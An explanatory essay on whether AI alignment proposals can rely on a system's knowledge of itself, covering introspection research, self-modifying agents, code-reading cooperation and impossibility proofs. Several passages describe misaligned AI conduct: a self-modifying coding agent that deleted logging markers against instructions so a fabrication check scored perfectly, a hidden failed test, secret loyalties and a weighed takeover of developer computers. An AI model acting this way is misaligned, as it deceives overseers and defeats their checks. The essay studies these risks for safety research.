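# Alignment proposals that assume perfect introspection, and the limits of self-knowledge in bounded agents

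## What it means for an agent to know itself

AI alignment is the work of getting artificial intelligence systems to pursue what their developers and users intend. Some proposals rely on the system's knowledge of itself. A developer might ask the system what it wants, or how it would act with more freedom, and trust the reply. Or the system might consult its own values before it acts, and hand the decision to a human when it finds that it is unsure of them. The safety of both approaches depends on how well the system knows itself, and an agent with limited resources may never know itself well enough.

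In this literature, an agent is anything that picks actions in pursuit of goals, such as a person, a chess program, or an assistant that books flights. A bounded agent has limited computing time, memory and information, as all real agents do. An agent's self-model is the part of its picture of the world that represents the agent itself. A warehouse robot's self-model may include little more than its position and battery charge, while a person's includes her life history and many beliefs about her own character, some of which are wrong.

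Suppose an AI assistant runs on a language model, a neural network that its developer trained first to continue text and then to answer requests. A user asks the assistant whether it would ever deceive her, and it says no. What would the assistant have to know for her to have any reason to believe that answer?

### What there is to know

An agent might know its present internal states. For the assistant, these are its activations, the numbers the network computes while it processes the question, and whatever those numbers encode, perhaps including a representation of its own reply as false. Knowledge of this kind covers a short stretch of time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) gives the example of a voter who can introspect her attitude to an election today, but not the gloom she will feel in November if her candidate loses. With a perfect view of its present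 state, the assistant could tell whether it is lying at this moment, but the user's question, which used the word "ever", was not limited to this moment.

A system could detect a state in itself and still be wrong about what that state did, and so misunderstand the reasoning behind its own answer. The assistant may have said no because it weighed its principles, or because training rewarded that reply and the principles, though it does represent them, had no influence on the output.

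A system also has dispositions, which are what it would do in a given kind of situation, including situations it has never met. The user's question, read literally, is about these dispositions, including what the assistant would do under a deadline, on instructions from a dishonest employer, or in circumstances nobody has thought of yet.

Values are what the system treats as worth pursuing or avoiding for its own sake. Two assistants could behave identically in every conversation so far, one because it cares about honesty and the other because it expects to get caught if it lies, and they would behave differently the first time detection became impossible. Many philosophers think values consist partly of dispositions. If so, knowing one's values is at least as hard as knowing one's dispositions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) uses the example of wanting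 lemonade, which partly consists of being disposed to go to the refrigerator when one believes there is lemonade in it. It is hard to see how anyone could observe such a disposition just by looking inward.

### How a true self-report can come about

A self-report is any statement a system makes about its own states, reasoning, conduct or values. It can be true for quite different reasons.

Introspection means forming a belief or report about one's own internal state that causally depends on that state. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, use roughly this definition, which they call lightweight. It requires the report to be accurate and causally linked to the state it describes. A report that only imitates how humans talk about their inner lives does not qualify.

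Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, think that an accurate self-report caused by the state it describes isn't enough for introspection. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature, wakes him and shows him the thermometer. He reads it and says correctly that he has a fever. His body caused the reading and the reading caused his report, yet nobody would say he had introspected. He lacked privileged access, a way of learning facts about oneself that isn't available to an outside observer with the same inputs, outputs and computing power. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the everyday example of hunger, which a person knows she has without having to watch what she does. Song and colleagues' definition requires privileged access, so a system introspects only if its way of finding out about its internal states is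 more reliable than anything an outsider could do with the same amount of computation or less. They don't require perfect reliability.

The dispute is partly about a word, but it has a practical side. If the assistant learns about itself only by rereading its own transcript, the developer can give the transcript to a different model and get the same information from a source with less reason to flatter the assistant. A self-report adds something when it carries information that outsiders cannot get as cheaply. (Experimenters add technical criteria of their own. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, for example, requires that the causal path not run through text the model has already produced.)

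Self-prediction is forecasting one's own behaviour, by any method. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) count it as introspection when the system could not have derived the answer from its training data. They suggest self-simulation as one possible mechanism, in which the model internally works out what it would say and then reads off some property of the result. Lindsey prefers to call this self-modelling and reserves "introspection" for access to internal states. His usage is clearer here because each ability can occur without the other. An assistant that had read its developer's published test results might predict its own conduct very well without access to its internal states. Another might correctly detect that it has no intention of deceiving anyone now, yet be unable to predict what it will do under pressure next month.

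A system can also learn about itself from records of its past behaviour. For example, the assistant might search the logs of ten thousand old conversations, find no deception and conclude that it is honest. The logs are decent evidence of its honesty in similar conversations, but only weak evidence of its honesty in other kinds. On some philosophical accounts, people learn much of what they know about their own desires in a similar way, by interpreting their behaviour and passing thoughts, so the method is not inherently inferior. But it requires a record of relevant past behaviour, which a language model may not have access to because many copies of the same network run at once without sharing a memory.

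Candour, the willingness to report what one knows about oneself, is separate from all of these. An assistant with excellent self-knowledge but no candour could know that it would deceive the user and deny it. Candour without self-knowledge matters more to the objection. *Will misaligned AIs know that they're misaligned?*, an exploratory blog post, calls an AI misaligned if it pursues goals fairly coherently across contexts and behaves egregiously in some of them. The AI is unknowingly misaligned if it is less sure of its own future bad behaviour than its overseers are. One of the post's examples is a model that is unaware of its secret loyalty until it sees the password that activates it. Another is a model that has never considered seizing power, and decides to do so only when an unmissable opportunity forces it to think the matter through. If asked beforehand whether it would ever deceive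 its user, either model might sincerely say no, and a lie detector would not flag the answer because the model would not be lying.

We can also hear the assistant's "no" as a promise. A woman whose husband asks whether she will ever leave him does not usually consult the divorce statistics for people like her. She makes up her mind, or says that she already has. Some philosophers hold that we know our own beliefs and intentions in this way, by committing to them rather than observing them. The assistant could likewise consider whether deceiving users is wrong, conclude that it is, and declare itself against it. But this may produce a new judgement instead of revealing one the assistant already held, and whether the judgement governs its later behaviour depends on its dispositions. A promise therefore doesn't remove the need for self-knowledge, because both the user and the assistant still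 have to find out whether the assistant keeps its promises.

### Having the source code is not enough

A developer could give the assistant a file with its complete source code and its weights, the numbers fixed by training that determine how the network responds. The assistant would not necessarily know everything about itself as a result, though this access may seem to give software an advantage over people.

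An agent that knew its own source code would have a complete description of itself, but it might not know what follows from that description. For example, a few lines of code can search the even numbers greater than 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and stop on finding it. Goldbach raised the question of whether such a number exists in 1742, and generations of mathematicians could not say whether the program would ever stop, even though they could easily have understood its code. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the obstacles to reasoning faced by agents that are part of the world they act on, explains this gap in terms of logical omniscience, the assumption in standard Bayesian theory that an ideal reasoner assigns probability 1 to every logical truth. If such a reasoner knew its own source code, it should also know what it was going to do. Real agents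 need time to work out the consequences.

The assistant's problem is manageable for a single situation, because someone can run the network on that situation and look at the result. The word "ever" makes the problem hard because it covers every possible situation. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are 10<sup>500</sup> possible messages of only 100 tokens, far too many to run. We can only test a sample or find a general argument that covers every case.

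Demski and Garrabrant also point out that size limits self-knowledge. An agent that modelled its surroundings in every detail would have to model itself in every detail too, since it is part of them. Its self-model, though only one part of the agent, would then have to be as big as the whole. A program can still store its own source code, because it can contain a compact recipe for reproducing its text, but it is harder for it to track everything it does as it runs, since that includes the tracking itself. Self-reference causes further problems, and there are proofs that some self-predictions must fail.

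### How accurate is accurate?

In philosophers' terms, perfect self-knowledge requires both infallibility and omniscience. An agent is infallible about a mental state if it cannot be wrong when it believes it is in that state. It is omniscient about the state if it cannot be in that state without knowing it. Infallibility alone is not enough, because an assistant that never formed any beliefs about itself would be trivially infallible but no help to a user who asked about its mental states.

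The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that few if any philosophers now claim that we are infallible about all our mental states, or that we are aware of all of them. It gives the example of Kate, who believes her therapist when he tells her that she distrusts her mother. He is mistaken, so Kate has a false belief about her own attitude and fails to notice her real one. A language model that learned its self-description from its developer's documents is in much the same position.

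Calibrated self-knowledge is a more modest aim. An agent is calibrated if its stated probabilities match the frequencies of its behavior. For example, a calibrated assistant deceives in 10 percent of the situations where it gives itself a 10 percent chance of deceiving. It can still be wrong about individual cases. Calibration alone is not enough for safety. An assistant that deceives in 1 percent of conversations and answers "1 percent" for every conversation is perfectly calibrated, but it cannot tell the user which ones to worry about. It also has to discriminate, giving higher probabilities to situations where it is more likely to deceive.

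Self-knowledge that merely beats chance is weaker still. It shows that a system has some information about itself, but it can be far too unreliable for a developer to depend on for important decisions.

Even a high score for self-prediction can mislead when the behavior being predicted is rare. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the assistant would deceive in 1 of every 1,000 situations, and that its yes-or-no prediction is right 99 percent of the time, both where it would deceive and where it would not. Over 100,000 situations, it deceives in 100 and predicts 99 of those, but it also gives 999 false alarms, so only about 9 percent of its 1,098 warnings are true. The warnings are still very useful for showing a human where to look, because they raise the chance of finding deception from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 11. They can't guarantee honesty, because the assistant also deceives once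 after predicting that it would not.

### The objection in four premises

The objection has no canonical statement. Parts of it turn up in separate literatures, and the following is a reconstruction.

1. Some alignment proposals work only if the system knows itself accurately.
2. A bounded agent cannot have complete and certain knowledge of itself.
3. The self-knowledge of real AI systems falls well short of accurate.
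4. The shortfall defeats the proposals.

Whether the objection succeeds depends on what "accurately" means. If a proposal requires perfect self-knowledge, the impossibility claim in premise 2 is enough to refute it, without any measurements. If it requires only good self-knowledge, that claim is irrelevant, and the objection must be based on how large the shortfall is and how much harm it does. An argument that switched between these meanings would look much stronger than it is.

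Researchers' hopes lend Premise 1 some support. Binder and colleagues write that one could simply ask a model about its beliefs and goals instead of painstakingly analysing its workings. Song and colleagues say that a failure to introspect would limit how far we could trust an AI's reports about its own states. One could refute the premise by showing that the proposals either tolerate false self-reports or get the information they need from another source, such as behavioural tests.

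The impossibility claim, that no bounded agent can have complete and certain self-knowledge, is the most secure of the four and probably the least damaging. Refuting it would take a flaw in the proofs or an actual counterexample, and neither seems likely. But an agent can know one thing about itself without knowing everything. For example, an agent that can only output the time of day will never insult anyone, and it could prove this about itself with modest reasoning ability. Showing that an agent cannot know whether it would deceive therefore takes a further argument.

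Premise 3 is empirical, and whether it holds can change with each generation of models. Lindsey calls the introspective capacity he found "highly unreliable and context-dependent" but says it may improve as models do, and the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence on privileged access as mixed. Self-reports that matched independently checked facts, in situations unlike anything in training, would refute the premise. Some people already expect ignorance to be uncommon in misaligned AIs, where it would matter most. *Will misaligned AIs know that they're misaligned?* guesses at a 25 percent chance that a misaligned AI of the near future could not learn its values by introspection, a 30 percent chance that it could not learn them by reflecting on its conduct, and a 60 percent chance that humans could discover them through research while the AI could not. Multiplied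 together, these give 4.5 percent. The post presents these as quick guesses, but they suggest that the premise could turn out false.

Most of the disagreement ought to be about whether imperfect self-knowledge defeats a proposal. It does not if overseers treat self-reports as one kind of evidence among several, or if the system can tell when it is uncertain and says so. Much then depends on how the errors are distributed. Scattered errors are tolerable because a user can ask again in different words and compare the answers. But if an assistant is right about itself everywhere except in the one situation where it would act against its user, it will give the same wrong answer however often she asks.

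## What self-knowledge different alignment proposals need

Premise 1 of the objection is that some alignment proposals work only if the system knows itself accurately. Six families of proposals rely on self-knowledge, but to very different degrees. How much a proposal relies on it can be judged partly by asking what would happen if the system were wrong about itself, and whether an outsider could supply the same information.

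### Proving a rewrite safe before making it

The proposals that require the most self-knowledge concern agents that change their own code. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that decides on rewrites, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful.

The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a proof searcher. The searcher reasons from axioms that describe the machine's hardware, its initial code, whatever its designers know about the environment, and its utility function, a formula for scoring outcomes (for example, by the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life). It tries out pairs of candidate rewrites and proofs until it proves a statement of the form

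*u*(switch to the new program now) > *u*(keep the present program and go on searching)

where *u* is expected utility. The right-hand side already includes any better rewrite that the searcher might find later, so the machine does not settle for a small gain when waiting would pay more.

In one respect this takes less self-knowledge than it seems to, because the machine only has to prove which side is larger, and it can do that without calculating either. Schmidhuber's example is a rewrite that doubles the speed of one of the proof searcher's subroutines. If making the change takes a negligible part of the machine's lifetime, it is worth making whatever the exact gain. The machine cannot read its whole state, because its instruction pointer, the number that marks its place in its own program, changes many times while the machine is reading it. The machine can sometimes, but not always, deduce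 such a value by analysing its code.

But what the machine does know about itself has to be certain. It only misses an improvement if it fails to find a proof, but if one of its axioms is false, a valid proof can lead it to make a disastrous rewrite. Suppose an axiom states that a hardware instruction copies a block of memory when it actually erases it. The machine could prove that a rewrite using this instruction is beneficial, then erase part of its own code by carrying out the rewrite. The proof also covers only what is in the utility function, so it doesn't protect anything the designers cared about but left out.

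One reason for such a strict standard is that small risks add up over many rewrites. If each rewrite has a 99.9 percent chance of preserving the agent's goals, and the risks are independent, the chance that the goals survive 1,000 rewrites is 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 37 percent.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) studied a harder version of the problem, in which an agent builds a successor more intelligent than itself. MIRI's *New report* (2015) explains that the agent cannot predict the successor's actions in detail, because if it could, it would already be as smart as the successor. It has to trust the successor on general grounds. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone who plans her driving route before visiting a new city but relies on her future self to work out the individual steps. The LessWrong forum entry *Tiling Agents* describes trust in a deterministic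 logical system as the ability to prove that whatever a successor concludes will be true. Löb's theorem, a result about what formal systems can prove about their own proofs, blocks the most direct way of getting that trust. MIRI studied formal proofs because they were the best formal model it had of this kind of abstract reasoning, though it did not expect real agents to act entirely on them.

So premise 1 is true of these designs, but the self-improving systems that people have built work without the proofs. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that for years no one found a feasible way to build a Gödel machine, and that later systems replaced proof with testing. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) think that most changes to an AI system cannot, in practice, be proved beneficial. For instance, a new testing tool may help a coding agent in one setup but confuse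 it in another.

Their system lets a coding agent edit its own code, then runs each new version on programming tasks. It keeps every version that can still edit code and picks high scorers more often for further modification. Over 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on one benchmark rose from 20 to 50 percent. The agent chose each change by reading logs of its past attempts, and an outside test measured whether the change had helped, so the agent could be quite wrong about itself and still improve. But Wang, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that an agent's benchmark score doesn't reliably indicate its potential for further self-improvement.

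### Cooperating by reading code

Proof plays a more modest part in work on agents that can read each other's source code. The usual setting is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) uses a version in which both players get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other player does, each does better by defecting, so ordinary game theory predicts that both will defect, although both would prefer mutual cooperation.

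If the players are programs that can inspect each other beforehand, cooperation becomes possible. CliqueBot cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. It is safe but brittle, since adding an irrelevant comment to one copy makes both defect. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) analyses FairBot, which cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it and defects otherwise.

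Two FairBots cooperate when they play each other. Anyone can see from their code that a proof of mutual cooperation would cause mutual cooperation, and by Löb's theorem, the same result that obstructs self-trust, this is enough for such a proof to exist. Most people would expect both to defect, because each seems to be waiting for the other to move first. Critch reports that all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he had seen try the question, himself included, got it wrong at first.

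Barasz and colleagues proved their results for idealised agents with no limit on proof length. Critch showed that bounded agents can also cooperate this way. His FairBot searches only for proofs shorter than *k* characters. Two FairBots cooperate if *k* is large enough and defect if it is too small to complete any proof. The result extends to agents with quite different code, as long as each cooperates when it finds a proof that the other will, and searches for proofs long enough to allow for the length of the other's code.

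FairBot needs little self-knowledge. It needs the text of its own program and a proof of one fact about one encounter, but not access to its internal states as it runs or any view about its values. It also fails safely, because if it can't find a proof in time, it gets 1 or 3 and, provided that its proof system is sound, never the 0 that goes to a cooperator whose opponent defects. Its main weakness, which has little to do with self-knowledge, is that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates when it could gain an extra point by defecting. A variant called PrudentBot avoids this by also requiring a proof that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects.

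*Math for AI safety* (2026) describes these games as a natural model for AI agents that do business with one another, and reports an automated pipeline that writes the cooperation proofs in Lean, a programming language for machine-checked mathematics. Applying the games to language models would be much harder, because a model's behaviour depends on billions of weights and nobody knows how to prove in a manageable number of steps that such a network will cooperate. Each side would also have to check that the code it has read is the code that will run.

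### Criticising one's own outputs

Language models can check their own work without proving anything. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model drafts a reply, criticises it against a written principle, and rewrites it. Anthropic trained the model on the rewritten replies, then on an AI's judgements of which of two replies better fitted the principles. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, from 2024, teaches a model the text of its safety rules and trains it to reason about them before it answers. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, extended the method to rules against covert conduct.

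If a principle forbids instructions for making a bomb, the critic has to recognise such instructions, whoever wrote them. A different model could critique the draft just as well, or better. When a model fails to notice that the chemicals in its draft are explosive, it is usually because it doesn't know enough chemistry.

Rules about covert conduct require somewhat more self-knowledge. If a coding assistant leaves a failed test out of its summary, it may be keeping the summary short or hiding the failure. The model has to rely on introspection when judging which it was doing. But a critic can flag the omission without knowing the motive, and the user can then ask about the test.

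### Reporting, repairing and bargaining

A developer might ask a system whether it has broken any rules, as in OpenAI's confession training, where a model reports its own violations after it answers. She might also ask about its goals. The question about rules is often easier, because logs show whether the system deleted a file the user asked it to leave alone. A question about goals concerns dispositions, which may never have appeared in a log.

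The accuracy required of the answers depends on how the developer uses them. If a reported violation leads to an investigation, a false report wastes some of an engineer's time, and a system that reports only half of its violations still exposes some that nobody would have found. If a report of no violations allows the system to work unsupervised, every violation it misses goes uncorrected. A developer who relied on such reports alone would need them to be nearly perfect, even if the same proposal could tolerate errors when reports only led to investigations.

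Another proposal is for an AI to reflect on its own values and repair the bad ones. Everitt (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, argues that self-modification is harmless only if the agent anticipates the consequences of the change and judges the resulting future by its current utility function. Suppose a cleaning robot could edit itself to be satisfied with dirty floors. Using its current goal, the robot would reject the edit because it leads to dirty floors. It would accept the edit if it used the goal it would have afterward, because dirty floors would satisfy that goal.

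This condition protects whatever goals the robot already has, good or bad. To repair its values, an AI also needs to notice where they fall short of some standard, such as what its developers intended. Demski and Garrabrant warn that humans and AIs may both lack a full understanding of their own goals, and that an agent that can't write out exactly what it wants will struggle to guarantee that its successor will pursue it. Modest repairs may not need that precision. A manager can discover that she forgives her friends' mistakes more readily than other people's, and correct for it, without a complete theory of her own values. An AI could do the same if humans checked each repair and could undo it. Without those checks, errors would accumulate, as in the calculation about 1,000 rewrites. All this assumes that reflection reveals bad goals, which experiments need to test.

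Bargains with misaligned AIs need another kind of self-knowledge. The developer offers the AI something it wants, perhaps computing resources for later use, in return for admitting its misalignment or doing honest work. The AI has to know whether it prefers the offer to its alternatives. For illustration, suppose it would value taking over its developer's computers at 100, gives itself a 10 percent chance of succeeding, and values the offer at 20. The attempt is worth 10 to it on average, so it should take the offer. It would still choose correctly if it undervalued the offer by 40 percent, at 12.

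An AI that was unknowingly misaligned would wrongly refuse a deal to confess its misalignment, because it would believe it had nothing to confess. Its refusal would do the developer little harm unless she took it as evidence that the AI was aligned. The AI also has to predict whether it will keep its side of the deal, though the developer can rely less on that prediction by paying in stages as the AI delivers.

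| Proposal | What the system must know about itself | How accurately | What happens if it errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving rewrites safe | Its hardware, code and utility function, and that the rewrite is an improvement | With certainty | No proof: it misses an improvement. False axiom: it may make a harmful rewrite |
| Cooperating by reading code | Its own source code and one consequence of it | By proof, but a proof of limited length is enough | Usually mutual defection |
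| Self-critique against principles | Very little; it mainly has to judge outputs | Well enough to improve on the first draft | Bad outputs get through, and training may reinforce them |
| Self-report | What it did, and sometimes why, or what it would do | Well enough to guide an investigation | False alarms and missed violations |
| Reflection and repair | Roughly what it values, and where it is unsure | Approximately, if humans can check and undo repairs | It keeps a bad value or damages a good one |
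| Bargains | Whether it prefers the offer to its alternatives | Well enough to rank them | It refuses a deal it should have taken |

If "accurately" means "with certainty", premise 1 is true of proof-based self-modification and little else in the table. Cooperation between programs also needs proofs, but only a very narrow set. If "accurately" means something weaker, the premise also covers self-reports, repairs and bargains. How much error these can tolerate depends on the kind of error.

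### When the errors are not random

Suppose a planning system generates 1,000 candidate plans, of which 10 are harmful. Before it acts, it checks each plan against its own values and throws out the ones that fail. The check catches 90 percent of the harmful plans and never rejects a harmless one, so one harmful plan remains along with 990 harmless ones.

If the system now picks a plan at random, it has a 1 in 991 chance of picking the harmful one. Without the check, the chance would have been 1 in 100, so an imperfect self-check has made the system about ten times safer. But planners pick the plan with the highest score. If the harmful plan scores highest, perhaps because it takes a shortcut that the check doesn't detect, the system will choose it every time, and the 90 percent catch rate will not have made the system any safer.

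More searching makes this worse. If the system considers 10,000 plans with the same proportion of harmful ones, about ten will get past the check, and only one of them has to rank highest for the system to choose a harmful plan. A check that catches 99 percent of harmful plans would bring the number back down to about one, so a tenfold increase in search cancels a tenfold improvement in the check.

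Demski and Garrabrant discuss this in terms of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what we care about once we optimise for it. In the mildest form, the only cause is noise. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone will get a worse team than the link between height and ability led him to expect, but he can correct for this statistically. Strong optimisation can also lead to unusual cases where the measure is barely related to the goal, and this problem may not show up while optimisation is weak. For example, a self-check that worked well on 100 ordinary plans could fail on the plan that scores highest out of a million.

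One proposed remedy is to optimise less hard. A quantilizer ranks a trusted range of options by score and picks at random from the top fraction *f*. If the average error over the whole range is at most *c*, the expected error of its choice is at most *c*/*f*, because in the worst case all the error is in that top fraction. In the example, a system that picked at random from the top tenth of the surviving plans would have at most about a 1 percent chance of choosing the harmful one, and one that picked from the top hundredth would have at most about a 10 percent chance. However, somebody has to supply the trusted range and estimate *c*, and a quantilizer has no special reason to keep this limit on its optimisation when it rewrites itself.

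Zhang and colleagues encountered a real case of selected error. The language model behind their coding agents sometimes wrote out the results of tests it had never run, and they had the system try to stop this. Their code added special markers to the log whenever an agent actually used a tool. A checking function, hidden from the agents while they modified themselves, then searched the model's own prose for those markers, which would show that the model was imitating a tool's output. The maximum score was 2.

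Over 150 rounds, the best agent that tackled the problem honestly scored 1.67. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but its model still made up test results. Against instructions, it had removed the code that wrote the markers the checking function looked for. A search that rewards high scores will favour such an edit whether or not the agent intended to cheat. Zhang and colleagues also found that such edits were more common when the agents could see the checking functions.

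### Letting a model debug itself

One response is to improve the system's view of itself. Liu and van der Schaar (2025) argue in *Position* that today's self-improving agents follow rigid routines that don't carry over to new kinds of task or keep up as the agents grow more capable. They want agents that can evaluate and adapt how they learn, which includes assessing their own capabilities. An agent that knew it was bad at long calculations could practise them or write itself a calculator. For safety, Zhang and colleagues suggest that a system that already improves its own coding could also work on its own transparency, if its tests rewarded that.

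A more ambitious proposal would let a model inspect its own weights. Interpretability researchers have software that helps them find which parts of a network contributed to an output. With the same tools, a model could trace one of its mistakes to a group of weights or to particular training examples, then propose a correction or even make it. For example, a medical assistant that kept recommending excessive doses for children might find that it was applying an association learned from adult patients' records.

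The case for this is that human researchers cannot examine every part of a large network by hand, and a system nobody can see into is even harder to oversee. Outsiders, including a second model, could also check a diagnosis of this kind by repeating the analysis with the same tools on the same weights. They couldn't do that with a report that rests on privileged access.

Critics of the idea fear that a model able to find and remove a bias could also find and hide a goal. They also worry that developers who keep adjusting a model until its inspections come back clean will reward anything that produces clean inspections, including concealment. If developers depend on the model for both diagnosis and repair, they have no independent way to tell whether the repair worked. Zhang and colleagues add that repeated self-modification could make a system's internal logic steadily harder for humans to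 follow.

Some of these risks come from letting the model edit itself, not from letting it inspect itself. A developer could let a model read its weights but leave the editing to people, and could keep some inspection results out of training so that the model doesn't learn to pass those inspections. Zhang and colleagues mention another option, a component that can evaluate and halt the rest of the system but that the rest cannot modify. Like any other check, this component would be imperfect, and a long enough search through self-modifications could find ones it fails to catch.

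## Why no agent can fully predict itself

Premise 2 of the objection is that a bounded agent cannot have complete and certain knowledge of itself. Mathematicians have proved several versions of this for self-prediction, mostly using the same technique. Arguments from limits on memory and information also support the premise and require much less mathematics.

### An agent that does the opposite

Suppose someone claims to have written a perfect predictor. This program takes the text of any agent, along with a yes-or-no question, and works out which answer the agent will give. A second programmer then writes an agent called Contrary, which handles every question as follows:

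1. It runs the predictor on its own text and the question.
2. If the predictor's output is "yes", it answers no.
3. If the predictor's output is "no", it answers yes.

Whatever the predictor forecasts, Contrary makes the forecast false. The predictor can avoid error only by never producing a forecast, and then Contrary never gets past step 1 and never answers. Upgrading the predictor to account for how Contrary works doesn't help, because the second programmer can put the upgraded version into step 1.

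Nayakar and Srikanth (2012), in *Uncomputability and free will*, use an agent of this kind to prove that no algorithm can predict every agent's choices. They also conclude that free will comes from something outside physics, but the proof doesn't support this, because Contrary is an ordinary computer program.

Philosophers have made similar arguments about people. Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, credits Karl Popper with suggesting in 1950 that paradoxes like those in Gödel's work on logic can prevent a system from predicting its own behaviour. He credits Donald MacKay with the idea, in 1960, that free choices have a kind of logical indeterminacy. Suppose a friend scans a woman's brain and works out that she will order soup. The forecast may be correct as long as she doesn't hear it. Once she does, her brain is no longer in the state her friend scanned, and she can order salad.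 According to Nayakar and Srikanth, MacKay denied that his argument had anything to do with Gödel or Turing. His argument does differ from theirs, because the woman only needs to hear the forecast, not read a description of herself.

Contrary defeats its predictor because it sees the forecast before it acts and is programmed to do the opposite. An agent programmed to do whatever the predictor forecast would make either forecast correct. Most agents never see forecasts of their behaviour, and this argument doesn't show that they are hard to predict. Letting the predictor answer at random in cases like Contrary also removes the contradiction, and theoretical devices called reflective oracles are based on this idea.

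### From one agent to all programs

Alan Turing used the same trick in 1936 on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. If a program H could always tell, we could write a program D that takes the text of any program P and uses H to find out whether P would stop when given its own text. D then runs forever if P would stop, and stops if P would run forever. When D is given its own text, it stops if and only if it runs forever. This is impossible, so H cannot exist.

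In 1953 Henry Rice extended this result from halting to every property that some programs have and others lack, provided the property concerns what a program does rather than how its text is written. No algorithm can decide such a property correctly for all programs.

No general test can determine whether an assistant will ever deceive its user. Suppose we take any program M and build an assistant that silently runs M before doing anything else. If M stops, the assistant tells the user a lie; otherwise it never says anything. A test that could determine whether this assistant would ever deceive the user could therefore determine whether M stops, and Turing showed that no program can do that for every M.

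Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, apply Rice's theorem to alignment in general. They assume there is already a judge function that takes an AI's input and output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. Even then, no verifier could determine from an arbitrary AI's code whether all its outputs would pass, because an adversary could build a model that runs the verifier on the model's own code and produces an unacceptable output if the verifier passes it.

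These theorems are about methods that must work for every program, so they do not show that the truth about a particular assistant is out of reach. For one fixed assistant, the answer to "will it ever deceive anyone?" is either yes or no. One of two trivial programs, which print only "yes" or only "no", is therefore correct, but it is hard to find out which.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem limits what some agents can prove about their own behavior. Suppose an agent is honest unless it finds a contradiction in the logical system it reasons with, and it searches for one whenever it is idle. If the system is consistent, the agent will never find a contradiction and so will never lie. But the theorem implies that a consistent system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so the agent cannot prove that it will always be honest. The example is artificial,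 but it shows that an agent can have a good disposition and be unable to prove it within its own logical system.

### Having the code without its consequences

Contrary needs its own text, and a reader might suspect a cheat here. If a program contained a copy of itself, wouldn't that copy have to contain another copy, and so on? The logician Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem, from 1938, removes the worry. For every computable procedure *f* that takes two inputs, there is a program *e* such that, for every *y*,

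*e*(*y*) = *f*(*e*, *y*)

In words, running *e* on input *y* gives the same result as applying *f* to the text of *e* together with *y*. A programmer can therefore write instructions that refer to "my own text" and be sure that some program carries them out. For Contrary, *f* runs the predictor on a text and a question, then reverses the output.

The program has two parts. The first only stores a piece of text, *t*. The second consists of instructions whose text is exactly *t*. These instructions first write out a line that stores *t*, which recreates the first part, and then add *t* itself, which recreates the second. The program now holds its complete text and can do whatever the programmer likes with it. No regress arises because the program uses its one stored copy of *t* twice, so *t* does not have to contain a copy of itself.

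Melo and colleagues mention a cruder method that works on ordinary computers, in which a running program copies the section of memory that holds its own code.

An agent can fairly easily have a complete description of itself and still not know what follows from it. Similarly, someone can read every line of a program that searches for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture without knowing whether it will ever find one. An assistant could learn how it would answer a question by running a copy of itself, but this would take about as long as answering the question.

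### When there is a deadline

Turing's proof gives programs unlimited time, which real agents don't have. Lloyd points out that if an agent has a deadline, and we count a missing answer at the deadline as a no, the halting problem disappears. Anyone can predict the agent's decision by running a copy until the deadline. The remaining difficulty is how long the prediction takes. He studies this by adapting a 1965 proof by Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns.

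Lloyd calls anything that takes in a problem and outputs yes or no a decider. Number all the deciders and all the problems, and set a deadline of *T* steps, where *T* can increase with the length of the decider's description and the problem. Then draw up a table of what each decider decides about each problem by the deadline. One corner of it might look like this (the entries are invented):

| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Problem 4 |
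|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1 | **yes** | no | no | yes |
| Decider 2 | no | **no** | yes | yes |
| Decider 3 | yes | yes | **yes** | no |
| Decider 4 | no | no | yes | **no** |

The diagonal entries, in bold, are yes, no, yes, no. Suppose some general method could work out any entry in the table within the deadline. We could use it to build a new decider called Flip. Given problem *k*, Flip works out the entry in row *k* and column *k* and gives the opposite answer. Its answers to the first four problems would be no, yes, no, yes.

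Reversing an answer takes almost no time, so Flip also meets the deadline and must have its own row in the table, say row 57. When Flip gets problem 57, it must look up its own answer and give the opposite, which is impossible. Therefore no general method can always work out the entries within the deadline. This kind of proof is called a diagonal argument, after the bold entries in the table, and Contrary is another version of it.

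A general method for predicting deciders must therefore sometimes take longer than the decider takes to decide. (Hartmanis and Stearns showed that Flip's answers can be worked out in a time of around *T*<sup>2</sup>.) In his summary, Lloyd makes the stronger claim that a time-limited decider takes longer to simulate her own decision than to make it. But his proof shows only that a method covering every decider must sometimes take longer. It does not show that any particular person or program lacks a quick way to predict a particular decision.

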